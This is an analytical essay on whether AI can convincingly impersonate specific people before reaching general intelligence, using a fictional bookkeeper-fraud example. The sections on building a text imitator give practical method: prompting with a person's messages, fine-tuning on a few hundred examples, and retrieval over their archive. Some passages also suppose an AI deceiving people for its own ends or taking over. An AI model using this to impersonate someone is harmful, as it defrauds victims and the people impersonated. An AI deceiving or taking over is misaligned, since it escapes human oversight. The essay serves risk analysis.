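# Convincing impersonation of specific people as a capability that arrives before general intelligence

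## What it takes to imitate a particular person

AI impersonation is the use of an AI system to produce text, speech or video that people will believe came from a particular real person. For writing, the system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People who work on AI safety care about impersonation partly because many plans for handling dangerous AI are meant to start when people see signs of general intelligence, meaning broad ability approaching the human level, and copying one person's writing style might require much less ability than that.

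Suppose a bookkeeper gets a chat message that seems to come from Ruth, who runs purchasing. It is written without capital letters and includes a complaint about a supplier they both dislike and a request to pay an invoice before lunch. What would a machine need to write this message and remain convincing when he replies?

### What there is to copy

Ruth's style shows in her messages whatever they are about: the missing capitals, her favourite words, the length of her sentences, the emoji she overuses. On the telephone the imitator would also need her voice, which a voice clone (synthetic speech that sounds like one particular speaker) can supply. The imitator also needs her opinions, such as what she thinks of the supplier, and the memories she shares with the bookkeeper. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) adds an easily overlooked requirement, that the imitator respect the limits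 of what the person knows. It would be as suspicious for Ruth to suddenly explain Norwegian tax law as to have forgotten the Christmas party. Finally, the imitator needs to know her present situation, such as where she is this morning and what has happened to her since breakfast.

*AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), a framework for describing systems that imitate humans, separates form (how someone looks or puts things) from content (what they would say or do). It also separates fidelity, how faithfully a system copies a trait, from completeness, how much of the person it copies. This second distinction matters for the argument about timing because the message to the bookkeeper needs high fidelity over only a tiny part of Ruth: a few lines of chat, one working relationship and one request. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a standard set of test questions for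 imitating people, divides the job more finely into consistency of opinion, recall of memories, reasoning, vocabulary, tone and sentence structure. Recall was among the tested models' weakest abilities.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, had thirty volunteers play a text game in groups of three who knew each other well. One player chatted with the other two and had to say which was a named friend and which was the impostor. In interviews afterwards, the players talked about style, personality and biographical facts, and most groups relied on only four of twelve signals: word choice, small habits such as typos and emoji, and signs of conscientiousness and extraversion. Values and preferences rarely came up. The game's rules partly explain these results, so they are less encouraging for an imitator than they look. Players discussed set topics, such as getting a baby elephant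 off the roof of a skyscraper, and could forfeit their prize for asking unrelated personal questions. Outside the game, someone who suspects an impostor can ask anything.

Questions about the present seem to be the most effective at exposing an imitation. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, judges who asked about a recent Super Bowl show, or about where the other person was at that moment, consistently identified the machine. A model with web search can now look up a half-time show, but it can't find out whether Ruth is limping today unless she has mentioned it somewhere the model can read.

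### Seeming human and seeming to be Ruth

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to tell them apart. Language models now do well at it. Wellyanto and colleagues cite experiments by Jones and Bergen in which judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for the human in 73% of games. But the machine in those games didn't have to imitate a particular person. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed a volunteer's real replies and machine-written ones to strangers and to the volunteer's acquaintances. Only the strangers preferred the best of the machine-written replies to the real ones.

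Personalisation tailors a message to its recipient, whereas impersonation copies its supposed sender. A message to a bookkeeper might do both, mentioning the bookkeeper's month-end deadline to personalise it and leaving out capital letters to imitate Ruth, the supposed sender, who writes that way. Spear-phishing (a fraudulent message for one chosen recipient, often in the name of someone the recipient trusts) tends to mix the two, so a high success rate for AI-written phishing may be very weak evidence of how well the machine copied the supposed sender.

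### Building a text imitator

A modern language model already writes fluently in many styles, and nearly all of the builder's work lies in pointing it at one person.

The simplest way to imitate a particular person is to put examples of their writing in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. Shi and colleagues used one snippet of between 15 and 38 real messages. Wellyanto and colleagues, whose system imitated their own lead author, added his scores on a personality test, notes on his style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Prompting doesn't change the model itself. The model picks up conspicuous habits and any facts stated in the prompt, but its default manner tends to show through, as over-polished or over-eager replies, or as caricature. One of the lead author's friends, for example, complained about the emoji. The model may have a head start with public figures because,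 as *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) points out, they leave far more public text to learn from than ordinary people do.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples. The builder cuts a person's message history into pairs, each made of a conversation up to some point and the reply the person sent, and trains the model to produce replies closer to the real ones. The model mostly learns manner, such as brevity, tone and stock phrases, which nobody would think to put in a list of instructions. Shi and colleagues found that 500 examples were enough to match their best prompted model, and put the computing cost of their approach below five dollars. The fine-tuned models sometimes changed the subject for no visible reason, and Shi and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause. People in real chats often react to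 events outside the chat, and the message history contains only the reaction.

The imitating program gets its facts and opinions mainly by retrieval. The builder stores the person's old messages in a searchable archive, and when a new message arrives, the program finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the prompt. Wellyanto and colleagues used an archive of about 434,000 messages, sent and received between 2013 and 2024, and their program retrieved fifty passages for each reply.

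Guo and colleagues compared these tools on one volunteer's messages and found that fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, retrieval with opinions and preferences, and the two together did best. They give the example of a question about favourite films and shows. The fine-tuned model named two genres in a few breezy words and asked the question back. Retrieval without fine-tuning brought up *The Lord of the Rings*, in a voice that could have been anyone's. The combined system was brief and mentioned *Interstellar*. (It's a slightly awkward example, because the last two answers disagree about what the volunteer mostly likes.)

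Simple retrieval also tends to return outdated or disconnected fragments. To avoid this, Shi and colleagues had a language model summarise each archive in layers, from single conversations up to long-running patterns in a person's life. The system could then start from the general pattern and work down to the detail. Even so, the imitator sometimes brought up a remembered detail in a chat where it didn't belong.

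None of this gives the machine any information about Ruth's morning, because an archive ends on the day someone copied it. A live connection to her messages could provide it, and such connections now exist for ordinary purposes. Wellyanto and colleagues note that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages.

### The argument in five premises

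The worry about timing runs as follows, with a fifth premise that is really the conclusion.

1. Imitating a particular person needs little general competence, meaning ability across many kinds of task, including long and unfamiliar ones.
2. Such an imitation is good enough to convince the people who matter.
3. Convincing those people leads to real deception or persuasion: they pay, disclose something or change their minds.
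4. Safeguards respond to general competence. The main ones are frontier safety frameworks, in which developers publish which dangerous capabilities they test for and the level of tested ability (the capability threshold) at which they require stronger protection.
5. So the safeguards come late.

Much of this thinking comes from fairly tentative writing about persuasion in general. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, speculated about the harm such tools could do without general intelligence, but expected slow progress and improving defences. Beth Barnes, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, argued that language models are very good at mimicking markers of identity, and that persuading someone over minutes or hours needs only short-range planning. Persuasive AI might therefore arrive some years before systems capable of long-range strategy, though she gave none of the versions she considered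 more than a 30% chance of arriving even one year earlier. She also seems to have had in mind signs of belonging to a group, which are surely easier to fake than the identity of a particular person. Applying her argument to impersonation therefore requires separate evidence.

The first two premises have to be true of the same imitation. It's easy to think of a crude copy when judging premise 1 and an excellent one when judging premise 2, but then nothing follows from them. The audience threshold is how good the copy has to be to convince a particular person. It is low for a stranger who has only seen Ruth's name on an invoice, higher for the bookkeeper, and higher still for Ruth's sister.

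One rival view denies premise 1, the claim that imitation needs little general competence. If Ruth meets a new problem, a system imitating her has to work out what she would work out, and for that it needs whatever intelligence she has. In *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a debate between two invented characters, one of them goes further and argues that language models are predictors rather than imitators, and that predicting text written by many different humans takes superhuman ability. Someone who holds this view can grant that a three-line chat message doesn't take such ability. They would reply that the message fools the bookkeeper only until he starts asking questions, which moves the dispute to premise 2.

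On the other rival view, premise 3 (that convincing people leads to real deception) is false, and the harm depends on whether anybody checks. A flawless message gains the sender nothing if the bookkeeper has to ring Ruth on a number he already has before he pays, and it works no better than a clumsy one if he pays any request that reaches his inbox.

Neither rival needs to dispute premise 4, which is a factual claim about what developers have written down and what they do. A framework that tested for impersonation directly, and acted on the result, would defeat the argument even if the earlier premises were true. The conclusion also depends on a gap of some length before much more powerful AI arrives. Barnes granted that such AI might follow persuasive AI quite quickly, in which case persuasion on its own would no longer be the main worry.

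### Reading a pass rate

Most of the evidence on the first two premises consists of pass rates, meaning the share of conversations in which the judge mistakes the system for the real person. A pass rate means little unless the reader knows what options the judge was choosing between.

In the tests by Shi and colleagues, each judge talked for three minutes with either the acquaintance or a machine, then gave a verdict. Their best system passed 44% of the time. That figure should be compared with how often the same judges believed the real person, which was 70.5%, rather than with 100% or 50%, because a judge who always says "human" would give any system a perfect score. The judges believed the best system about 62% as often as they believed the real person.

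Wellyanto and colleagues made the judge pick between two partners, the system and the man it imitated, so a perfect copy would win about half the rounds. The system won 7 of 20, or 35%. With so few rounds, the 95% interval runs from roughly 18% to 57%, which includes the 50% expected of a perfect copy. They also point out that outdoing a human impostor, beating the real person and being indistinguishable from him are different claims. A system could do the first while failing badly at the others, since human impostors aren't always very good.

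With more candidates, the chance level falls. Guo and colleagues had judges rank six replies, one real and five from different systems, so a system whose replies came first a fifth of the time would do slightly better than chance. Du and colleagues set a four-option test in which the model picks out the person's real reply. Chance there is 25%, and on a subset where a majority vote of humans scored 66%, GPT-5 scored 60%. But that test requires the model to recognise a reply rather than write one, which is presumably easier.

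Studies of digital twins, models set up to answer surveys or make choices as a particular person would, often report average error. This can make a model look accurate even if it has learned nothing about that person. Most people are near the average on most questions, so a model that always guesses the average will usually be close. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) makes this point about personality questionnaires and compares each model with a guess based on the population alone.

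All of these judges knew they were taking part in a test. Wellyanto and colleagues argue that this makes them harder to fool than people in ordinary life, who mostly assume that a message comes from the apparent sender. That is probably right for idle chat, but it's less clear for a request to pay an invoice. Such a request may itself put the bookkeeper on his guard, and he can go and ask the supposed sender in person, which no judge in these experiments could do.

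## The case that impersonation comes early and deception runs ahead

The idea that AI might become dangerously persuasive before it becomes generally intelligent is older than ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted this in 2023, but Daniel Kokotajlo and Beth Barnes had already written out the reasons. Some of their reasons also apply to impersonating a specific person, but that case needs additional ones.

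### Persuasion before general intelligence

Kokotajlo published his post in November 2020, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. Most of the tools he had in mind would be used by a human persuader. They include software that works out which messages persuade which voters, feeds that choose what people read, and a "coach" that follows a conversation and suggests what to say next. Most of these already existed in weak form, and he saw no reason they couldn't improve before general intelligence arrived. He wrote that persuasion is "not an AGI-complete problem" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), meaning that a machine could solve it without being able to do everything else a person can.

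Perhaps Kokotajlo's best reason is that some ways of persuading people only work after being refined on many similar people. No human has time for that, but a system with records of millions of conversations might be able to do it. In an example with made-up figures, he imagined a system learning that a certain series of questions flusters people of a certain background, and that half of them then accept a conclusion the following week, compared with a tenth of people normally. Such a system would also learn from its mistakes much faster than an old-fashioned propagandist could. It wouldn't need to be brilliant, since he thought a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would already be a big deal.

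Still, he expected gradual progress and no huge shift in the balance between such tools and people's defences, and he gave a 5% chance that the problem mattered more than AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later called his subtitle, "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", a mistake. When a reader asked what defences he meant, he mentioned debate, searchable records of old conversations, and Wikipedia. These might help people judge whether a claim is true, but they wouldn't help a bookkeeper tell whether Ruth wrote a message, so Kokotajlo's optimism about defences doesn't extend to impersonation without a separate argument.

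In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Barnes defined "early" more exactly. Her benchmark was AI that can make plans across many areas over months, well enough to do 90% of a chief executive's job. She estimated how likely persuasive AI was to become possible at least a year before that, if somebody spent about $100 million on it. She gave 15% to her most extreme version, in which people talk to an AI avatar, knowing that it may be lying, and half of them trust it above their other sources of information for the next few days. She gave 30% each to a companion that influences its user's opinions about as much as a charismatic partner would, and to an assistant whose advice people trust over their friends'. She called all these numbers very made-up.

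She argued, in part, that practice is cheap. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats, each followed by a question about what the person now thinks. Skilled human persuaders also provide plenty of examples to copy. She guessed that persuading most people depends largely on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and faked sympathy, and much less on long, careful argument. Machine learning is likely to be good at those tactics, she thought.

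Her reasons for doubt were about as good. Evolution would have selected against people whom any stranger could talk into anything, so there are probably few easy persuasion tricks left to find. MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control programme, doesn't seem to have found any. Political canvassing seems to change few minds. The beliefs people report just after a chat may not last or affect what they do, in which case those 30 million conversations would partly train the system on the wrong thing.

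Barnes made the more detailed of the two arguments for early persuasion, but in a note at the head of the document she judged it too focused on whether persuasion arrives before AI that plans strategically towards goals its makers didn't intend. She thought the larger danger might be that persuasive systems distort how people reflect on what they want, even after developers have solved alignment in some narrow sense. Overall, she put the threat from persuasion at perhaps a tenth of the threat from ordinary alignment failure.

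### From persuading to impersonating

A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post about how an AI might gain political power by persuading people, objects that machines should overtake people at mathematics and programming long before they do at persuasion. The commenter argues that being persuasive has helped people have children for a very long time, so the human mind is probably well tuned for persuasion and hardly tuned at all for mathematics. The commenter adds that feedback on persuasion comes slowly, but suspects the objection may be wrong because language models already write good legal arguments. The objection to early superhuman persuasion seems reasonable, but an impersonator doesn't have to persuade better than any human. It only has to pass for a specific person, such as Ruth, and there are several reasons to think this is easier.

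Voices are the clearest example. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, as quoted by the cybersecurity news site SecureWorld, observed that most people can't mimic other people's voices realistically, whereas speech synthesis systems were already learning to. Clark (2018), who helped write the report, covered it in issue 83 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, along with a system from the Chinese company Baidu that cloned voices from a few samples. For the sound of a voice, at least, imitation and general intelligence seem to be separate abilities, since most people have general intelligence but can't imitate a colleague's voice, while a speech synthesiser can imitate it without general intelligence. Deciding what Ruth should say, in speech or in writing, is a harder case.

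A program imitating someone's words starts with an enormous supply of examples. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, think it plausible that language models trained on hundreds of billions of words are, or could become, powerful persuaders. The same training helps an impersonator more simply, since the model then only has to learn how Ruth differs from the average. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Mimetic Models*, describe something similar in chess, where programs have learned to play like a particular person from a fairly small sample of that person's games. Chess also suggests that imitation can depend on something other than skill, because a program imitating a mediocre player has to make that player's mistakes, and being able to beat the world champion doesn't obviously help with that.

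Quick feedback matters too, although neither Kokotajlo nor Barnes makes the point about imitating one person. A system learning to persuade has to find out whether somebody changed their mind. A system learning to imitate Ruth can check every attempt against what she actually wrote. If $c_i$ is a conversation and $r_i$ is Ruth's real reply to it, fine-tuning increases

$$\sum_i \log p(r_i \mid c_i),$$

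which measures how probable the model makes her real replies, given what came before them. Nobody has to sit and judge the results, because each old message comes with its own answer. That is probably part of why 500 messages were enough for Shi and colleagues, where Barnes was budgeting for 30 million conversations. The comparison flatters impersonation, though. The sum rewards the model for resembling Ruth in the messages she mostly sends, about lunch or late deliveries. She may never have asked anyone to pay a supplier they hadn't heard of, and then the archive gives no feedback at all on the one message a fraudster cares about.

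An impersonator can also take much of Ruth's thinking from her record. It may have taken her ten years of late deliveries to form her opinion of the supplier, but a model can copy that opinion from one old message in which she stated it. This step in the argument is also a reconstruction, though McIlroy-Young and colleagues come close to it when they separate a model's fidelity to its target from its generality, the range of situations it can handle. A short fraud needs very little generality, and there's no obvious reason why fidelity alone should require much intelligence. But their definition of a mimetic model requires it to act as the person would in new situations, which the record doesn't cover, and to respond to other people as it goes.

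The most important reason is probably trust. The evolutionary argument in *Risks from AI persuasion* applies to short conversations with people the listener has no reason to trust. The bookkeeper has reason to trust Ruth, so if he believes she is writing, Barnes's best reason for doubt no longer applies, even if the impersonator is no better at persuasion. People may also have few natural defences against this trick, since for most of human history nobody could copy a friend's face or voice, but that is speculation. Barnes doesn't apply her argument to impersonation, though she thinks friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than existing persuasion campaigns do.

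In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) draw on older psychological research to list the speaker's trustworthiness, apparent intentions and affiliations among the things that make persuasion work. They suggest that people may give a chatbot playing a mental health professional more credit than it deserves. They also list handicaps for AI persuaders, including people's frequent distrust of new technology and a machine's lack of body language and first-hand experience. Most of these handicaps disappear if the bookkeeper thinks he is talking to Ruth in a chat window, where he wouldn't expect to see body language anyway. Another commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* says that the same words work differently coming from a big, frightening man, a small child or an apparent AI. None of these writers extends the point to a known individual, and experiments are needed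 to settle whether a borrowed name makes a message more persuasive.

It's hard to find anyone who makes the whole argument outright. Kokotajlo comes close in a passage on social hacking, which involves phoning someone under a false identity to get them to do or reveal something. He described phishing as the cheap, automated and much less effective version, and imagined a self-spreading program as cheap as phishing and nearly as skilled as a human caller. He thought someone could already build one with GPT-3, but didn't know whether GPT-3 was capable enough to make it work. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine a scammer who poses as a trusted party through a long exchange, but they are writing about ethics and make no claim about what arrives first.

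Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reproduces part of a 2023 essay in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett warned that anybody could now make "counterfeit people". He was mostly worried about machines that pass as human, not as a specific person. Three years later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, backed Dennett and added that, with enough data, people can now fake anybody's appearance for almost nothing. That claim does cover specific people, but it is about cost and has no bearing on general intelligence. The full argument seems to combine claims that different people made separately, and few people, if any, have defended it as a whole.

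### From imitating to deceiving

Even if a model with little general competence can write as Ruth would, it may not be able to deceive the bookkeeper. Ruth presumably would never try to defraud her employer, so a faithful copy of her wouldn't either. Someone has to give the copy a purpose that Ruth doesn't have, without the bookkeeper noticing the difference. The more a request is worth to a fraudster, the less it will tend to look like something Ruth would ask for.

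Barnes expected long-range planning to take a while to arrive, but a human fraudster can do the planning. The fraudster decides whom to write to, what to ask for and when to give up, and the model only has to supply the wording. An AI system that deceives people for its own ends has to do all of that itself, and perhaps keep its story straight for weeks. The case for early deception is therefore considerably stronger for AI as a criminal's tool than for AI acting on its own, and people who worry mainly about rogue AI should be careful about using evidence from fraud.

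Trust in Ruth also has limits. The bookkeeper will take her word on which invoices are due, but he probably wouldn't change his vote because she told him to, or give her the payroll password. An impersonator gets only the trust that the real person has earned, and only on the subjects where she has earned it. Impersonation is therefore much better suited to small, specific deceptions than to the shifts in ideology that worried Kokotajlo. To change the bookkeeper's political beliefs, an impersonator would have to imitate someone whose political opinions he follows, and would probably have to keep it up for much longer than three lines of chat.

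A longer conversation gives an impersonator more chances to be caught. Suppose each reply has a 95% chance of not making the bookkeeper suspicious, independent of the others. The chance of raising no suspicion is about 86% after three replies and only about 36% after twenty. Real conversations won't follow this formula, because trust might build up as the chat goes on, or one odd reply might set off the kind of hostile questioning that consistently exposed the imitations built by Shi and colleagues. But the calculation shows how the same model could look convincing in a short test and fail in the long phishing exchange that McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine.

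A defender of the view can reply that a fraudster doesn't need to succeed every time. If each attempt costs almost nothing, he can try a thousand bookkeepers and live off the few who pay. This is a good reply, close to Kokotajlo's point that small improvements matter, but it rests the argument on low cost instead of accurate imitation. An impersonal message to a million people also finds a few victims, so a defender who relies on scale has to show that imitating Ruth raises the success rate enough to justify the effort of collecting her messages.

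Another way to narrow the gap is to build a model of the victim as well. McIlroy-Young and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who practises on a model of the interviewer, trying a boastful manner and then a modest one to see which gets a better response. With a real interviewer, the applicant would rarely get that many attempts, and the interviewer would learn something about the applicant from each one. A commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* applies the same idea to persuasion in general, saying that someone with a good enough simulation of a person could test arguments on it and keep the ones that work.

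Rehearsal of this kind might supply some of the judgement that a copy of Ruth lacks, though it isn't impersonation, since nobody mistakes the model for the bookkeeper. It would only help if the model correctly predicted his reaction to a request unlike any he has had before, and a model built from his old messages has very little evidence of that.

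## The case that full imitation needs general intelligence

People who deny premise 1 (that imitation needs little general competence) can accept that AI will write passable chat messages before it has general intelligence. They call this surface imitation and think imitating the whole person is a different and much harder task.

Proponents argue that full imitation needs general intelligence. Suppose a program could write every email that a certain mathematician would write. A colleague could then send it any problem she is able to solve, and the program would have to reply with a solution. The same goes for everything else she can do in writing. A program that imitates her without limit therefore has every ability she can show in writing, which for most purposes is general intelligence.

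An essay published by Conjecture, an AI safety company, quotes a 2019 post by a writer called Gurkenglas. Gurkenglas thought that if a language model could write one side of a Turing test and pass, people could immediately put imitated safety researchers to work on the alignment problem. This follows only if passing requires a researcher's full ability, which depends on what the judge may ask.

### Why Turing left the topic open

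Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, kept the judge and the witnesses in separate rooms so that looks and voices couldn't count. He liked questions and answers because they can cover almost any field of human activity. In one example, the judge asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers and a move in a chess endgame. The judge can also follow up, and Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it by rote. In his example of such an examination, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet. The candidate says it wouldn't scan, and they go on to discuss winter days, Christmas and Mr Pickwick. Each question depends on the last answer, so nobody could write all the replies in advance.

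Turing's specimen answers are easier than his questions, though. The witness declines to write the sonnet, claiming never to have been able to write poetry, then spends half a minute on the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred. Either answer would be plausible from an ordinary person. Turing's forecast was also modest. He thought that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. A program could meet that standard, as recent ones have, and still be nowhere near able to write all of the mathematician's emails.

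The open topic mattered a great deal in practice. According to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the committee behind the first Loebner Prize contest, which was based on Turing's test, realised that no program of the time had any chance at the original version. So it strictly limited the topic and restricted the tenor of the conversation.

### Predicting Ruth and passing for Ruth

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) introduced the idea that language models predict text rather than imitate the people who wrote it, and pointed out that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. One of his examples is a web page listing products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. To write the line "8633, 89, 97", someone only has to multiply 89 by 97. A model that has read as far as 8633 has to factorise it to predict the rest, and nobody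 has a practical way to do that for very large numbers.

He thought the same was true of predicting people. A man can make up a string of nonsense words ending in "mongo" without effort, but a mind that had given "mongo" even a 20% chance beforehand would have to understand him extraordinarily well. Likewise, an actress who could play him accurately enough to make exactly his mistakes would be less error-prone than he is.

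Fine-tuning a model on Ruth's messages gives it this kind of task, and the model can keep getting better at predicting her real replies long after it starts to sound like her. But an impersonator could replace "mongo" with any similar nonsense, because the listener doesn't know what the next word was going to be either. Yudkowsky himself says that predicting a particular thing generally takes more intelligence than producing a realistic one. His argument is therefore a good reason to think that predicting everything Ruth writes is extremely hard, but if anything it suggests that passing for her is easier.

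When the listener already knows the right answer, a realistic answer works only if it is also true. For example, the bookkeeper may remember what Ruth spilled at the Christmas party and ask her impersonator about it.

Readers debated Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that the task these models train on is harder than being a human. One commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* replied that a task's difficulty depends on how well it must be done. No one can predict the internet almost perfectly, but predicting it moderately well might be possible. Another reader took Yudkowsky to mean only that the pressure to improve doesn't stop at human level, which is equally true of chess or of calculating digits of pi, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this. Read that way, the claim seems right, but it concerns where training could eventually lead and has little bearing on how good a model must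 be to write a three-line message to a bookkeeper.

### A copy of the person or a guess at the text

Turing also described a way to imitate some machines perfectly without being clever. If a machine has a finite number of distinct states, someone can write a table of what it does next for each state and input. A computer with enough speed and memory can follow that table, and no judge could tell the computer from the original machine. Nobody has a table like this for Ruth. Her messages are a small sample of what she has said and done, and the imitator has to infer the rest.

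The same gap appears in AI safety researchers' plan to have AI models imitate them. Ideally, they would run a faithful simulation of a researcher for years in a quiet artificial environment. In practice, they can ask a language model to predict text, such as an article by that researcher dated 2050. The article is useful only if it contains ideas the researcher hasn't had yet, so the model has to go well beyond the record. A model that is very good at this might also predict that AI will have taken over the world by 2050, and that any article published then under the researcher's name will be written by an AI impersonating them. The most accurate prediction would then be the AI's article. An article dated next year would be safer to request and easier to predict, but less useful.

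There may be an everyday version of this. Suppose someone asks a pure text predictor to continue an email from Ruth that gives new bank details for a supplier. A fair number of such emails come from fraudsters, so the most likely continuation might be a fraudster's, including the small mistakes that fraudsters make. A faithful copy of Ruth would write something else. Today's chatbots may not behave like this, because developers now train them on much more than predicting text, but the example shows that predicting the text under someone's name can differ from imitating that person.

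Some people object that a language model never copies a real person. They say it has learned from millions of writers how people in general behave, so when someone asks it to imitate Ruth, it plays a generic character who shares her name and some of her traits but is someone else. The idea that models play characters is widespread. *The Bleeding Mind* gives a crude version, that the best way to predict a person is to simulate one, and warns that deep differences from people remain. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its own version and is unsure how complete it is.

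There is some evidence that models imitating people fall back on a generic character. *Position* (2025), which favours using language models as stand-ins for people in social research, lists generic and stereotyped answers among the main problems to solve. *Real or Robotic?* (2024) had models write the human's side of conversations with a chatbot. The models did better when the human's opening message resembled a language model's writing, as one would expect if they were mostly supplying a default character. Those models are old now, and the study concerned chatbot users in general rather than known individuals.

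The objection may not matter much for a short message. A bookkeeper asked to pay an invoice before lunch couldn't tell Ruth from a generic purchasing manager who writes like her. He would notice the substitution where Ruth differs from other purchasing managers, for example if she has refused for years to deal with one haulier and the imitator is willing to.

### A week of emails and a proof

Suppose a program answers the mathematician's email for a week. Most of it concerns meeting times, a reference for a student, and an invitation to review a paper, which the program could probably handle using her calendar and old messages. Then a student asks why a lemma in their draft is true. The program can suggest discussing it on Friday, much as Turing's witness got out of writing a sonnet, without making the student suspicious. But if it puts off every mathematical question this way, somebody will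 probably notice by the end of the week.

Her next proof is much harder, because the program first has to pick a problem she would pick. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) shared ten questions from their own research, whose answers they had not yet published, to test AI systems. They deliberately tested only the last stage of the work, proving a statement that somebody has already formulated. In their view, most of the important work in modern research is figuring out what the question is and building a framework for answering it.

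Finding the proof may no longer be the hardest part. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), thirty mathematicians refereed four AI systems' attempts at ten new problems. Seven of the problems got at least one passing solution, and one passing solution used a novel approach that impressed the referees. On another problem, no system made substantial progress. These results are from June 2026, and a third batch is planned for August to October, so they may already understate what AI can do. Anyone who holds that a research proof takes general intelligence now has to say either that these systems have it or that proofs don't need it. The second answer seems more natural. If it is right, the proof is a weaker example than it first looked, and the argument depends more on choosing the problem.

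The referees also found that the AI solutions tended to explain the routine steps carefully and rush through the difficult ones, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. This surface imitation of a proof might satisfy a non-specialist, but it didn't satisfy specialists.

Richard Schwartz wrote one of the problems, which was analogous to one he had already solved in print. Three systems solved it by adapting his earlier proof, and several of the submitted solutions copied his wording, in places line by line, including the labels. Abouzaid and colleagues observe that a human who submitted such a solution would be accused of plagiarism. Nobody had asked the systems to imitate Schwartz, but the result seems to be a rather good imitation of him. An expert's next piece of work is sometimes close to the last one, and in those cases a program can imitate the expert surprisingly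 well by copying.

How hard it is to imitate the mathematician therefore depends heavily on the exchange. A single reply only has to look right, but a week of replies also has to be consistent, because people will expect on Thursday what she promised on Monday. A student who wants a meeting has no reason to test her, but a suspicious co-author can keep asking about the step she skipped. The other person's expertise also matters, since her dean might be very suspicious and still be unable to tell a good proof from a bad one.

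### Who chooses the questions

Defenders of early impersonation can reply that a deceiver never has to face the hardest questions. Let $d(x)$ be how easily a given judge can tell the imitation from the real person when the conversation is about topic $x$. Then

$$\min_x d(x) \;\le\; \operatorname{mean}_x d(x) \;\le\; \max_x d(x).$$

How hard it is to imitate someone depends on the topic. A deceiver who picks the topic can choose an easy one, a friend who chats about whatever comes up tests something like the average difficulty, and a hostile examiner looks for the hardest topic. The case for early impersonation requires only that some topics be easy, while the case that full imitation needs general intelligence concerns the hardest topics, which can be far more difficult.

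*Human-Computer Conversation* describes the Loebner Prize contest after the organisers had dropped the limits on topic. The 1998 winner posed as a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island and using the internet to call for help. This role presumably helped the program, because it provided an obvious subject to talk about and an excuse for not knowing much else. However, winning only meant being harder to distinguish from a human than the other programs in the contest.

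Somebody impersonating Ruth has less freedom, because the role is fixed and the conversation has to end in a payment. The fraudster can choose the easiest conversation that leads to one, but Ruth may be much easier to imitate on the subject of lunch. The bookkeeper can also change the subject. Still, the fraudster can keep the exchange to a few lines and break it off if it goes badly, and one success may pay for many failures. Someone who had to pose as a company's chief executive for six months would lose most of these advantages, because other people would raise the topics and the impostor would have to make real decisions whose results everyone could see.

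The two views conflict only if they are about the same standard of imitation. One side has a good case that a program needs little general competence to imitate someone in a short exchange on a chosen topic with a person who isn't suspicious. The other side has shown that unlimited imitation requires at least the abilities of the person imitated, but this is nearly true by definition and leaves open how far a program can get without them. The two sides disagree about the cases in between, such as an hour's chat with Ruth's sister, who may know nothing about purchasing but knows Ruth very well.

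## The case that verification, not imitation quality, decides the harm

People who deny premise 3 (that convincing someone leads to real deception) can accept that a machine can pass for Ruth in a chat window and still expect this to change little, because they expect somebody to check. AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes* (2026) retells a banker's story about an urgent, very convincing email in which somebody's boss asked for an immediate payment. The boss was sitting in the next seat at the time. (AFP is the Association for Financial Professionals, an American trade body, and BEC stands for business email compromise, in which a fraudster writes in the name of a colleague or supplier.)

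### The argument from institutional adaptation

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, called fears about AI and misinformation overblown. One of their reasons was that the institutions that keep the news broadly accurate have "already evolved to accommodate new media, such as film and photography", although people could always fake both. They added that fact-checkers struggle less with deepfakes (AI-made images, video or sound) than with crude tricks such as cropping a photograph.

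A later count supports the same conclusion. The Knight Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* reports that the News Literacy Project found crude fakes seven times as often as AI-made content in known misinformation about the 2024 US election. But the count leaves out any fakes that nobody recognised, and those would tend to be the more convincing ones.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that AI had much less effect on the 2024 elections than people had predicted. Their reasons include the difficulty of mass persuasion and the way people decide whom to trust. The last reason is much less reassuring about impersonation than about anonymous propaganda, because an impersonator borrows the name of someone the victim already trusts. The 2023 paper also set aside as speculative the idea of chatbots that befriend people while posing as human, and it listed scams and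 identity theft among the problems that alarm about misinformation might overshadow. It would be unfair to cite either paper as a prediction that impersonation fraud will stay small.

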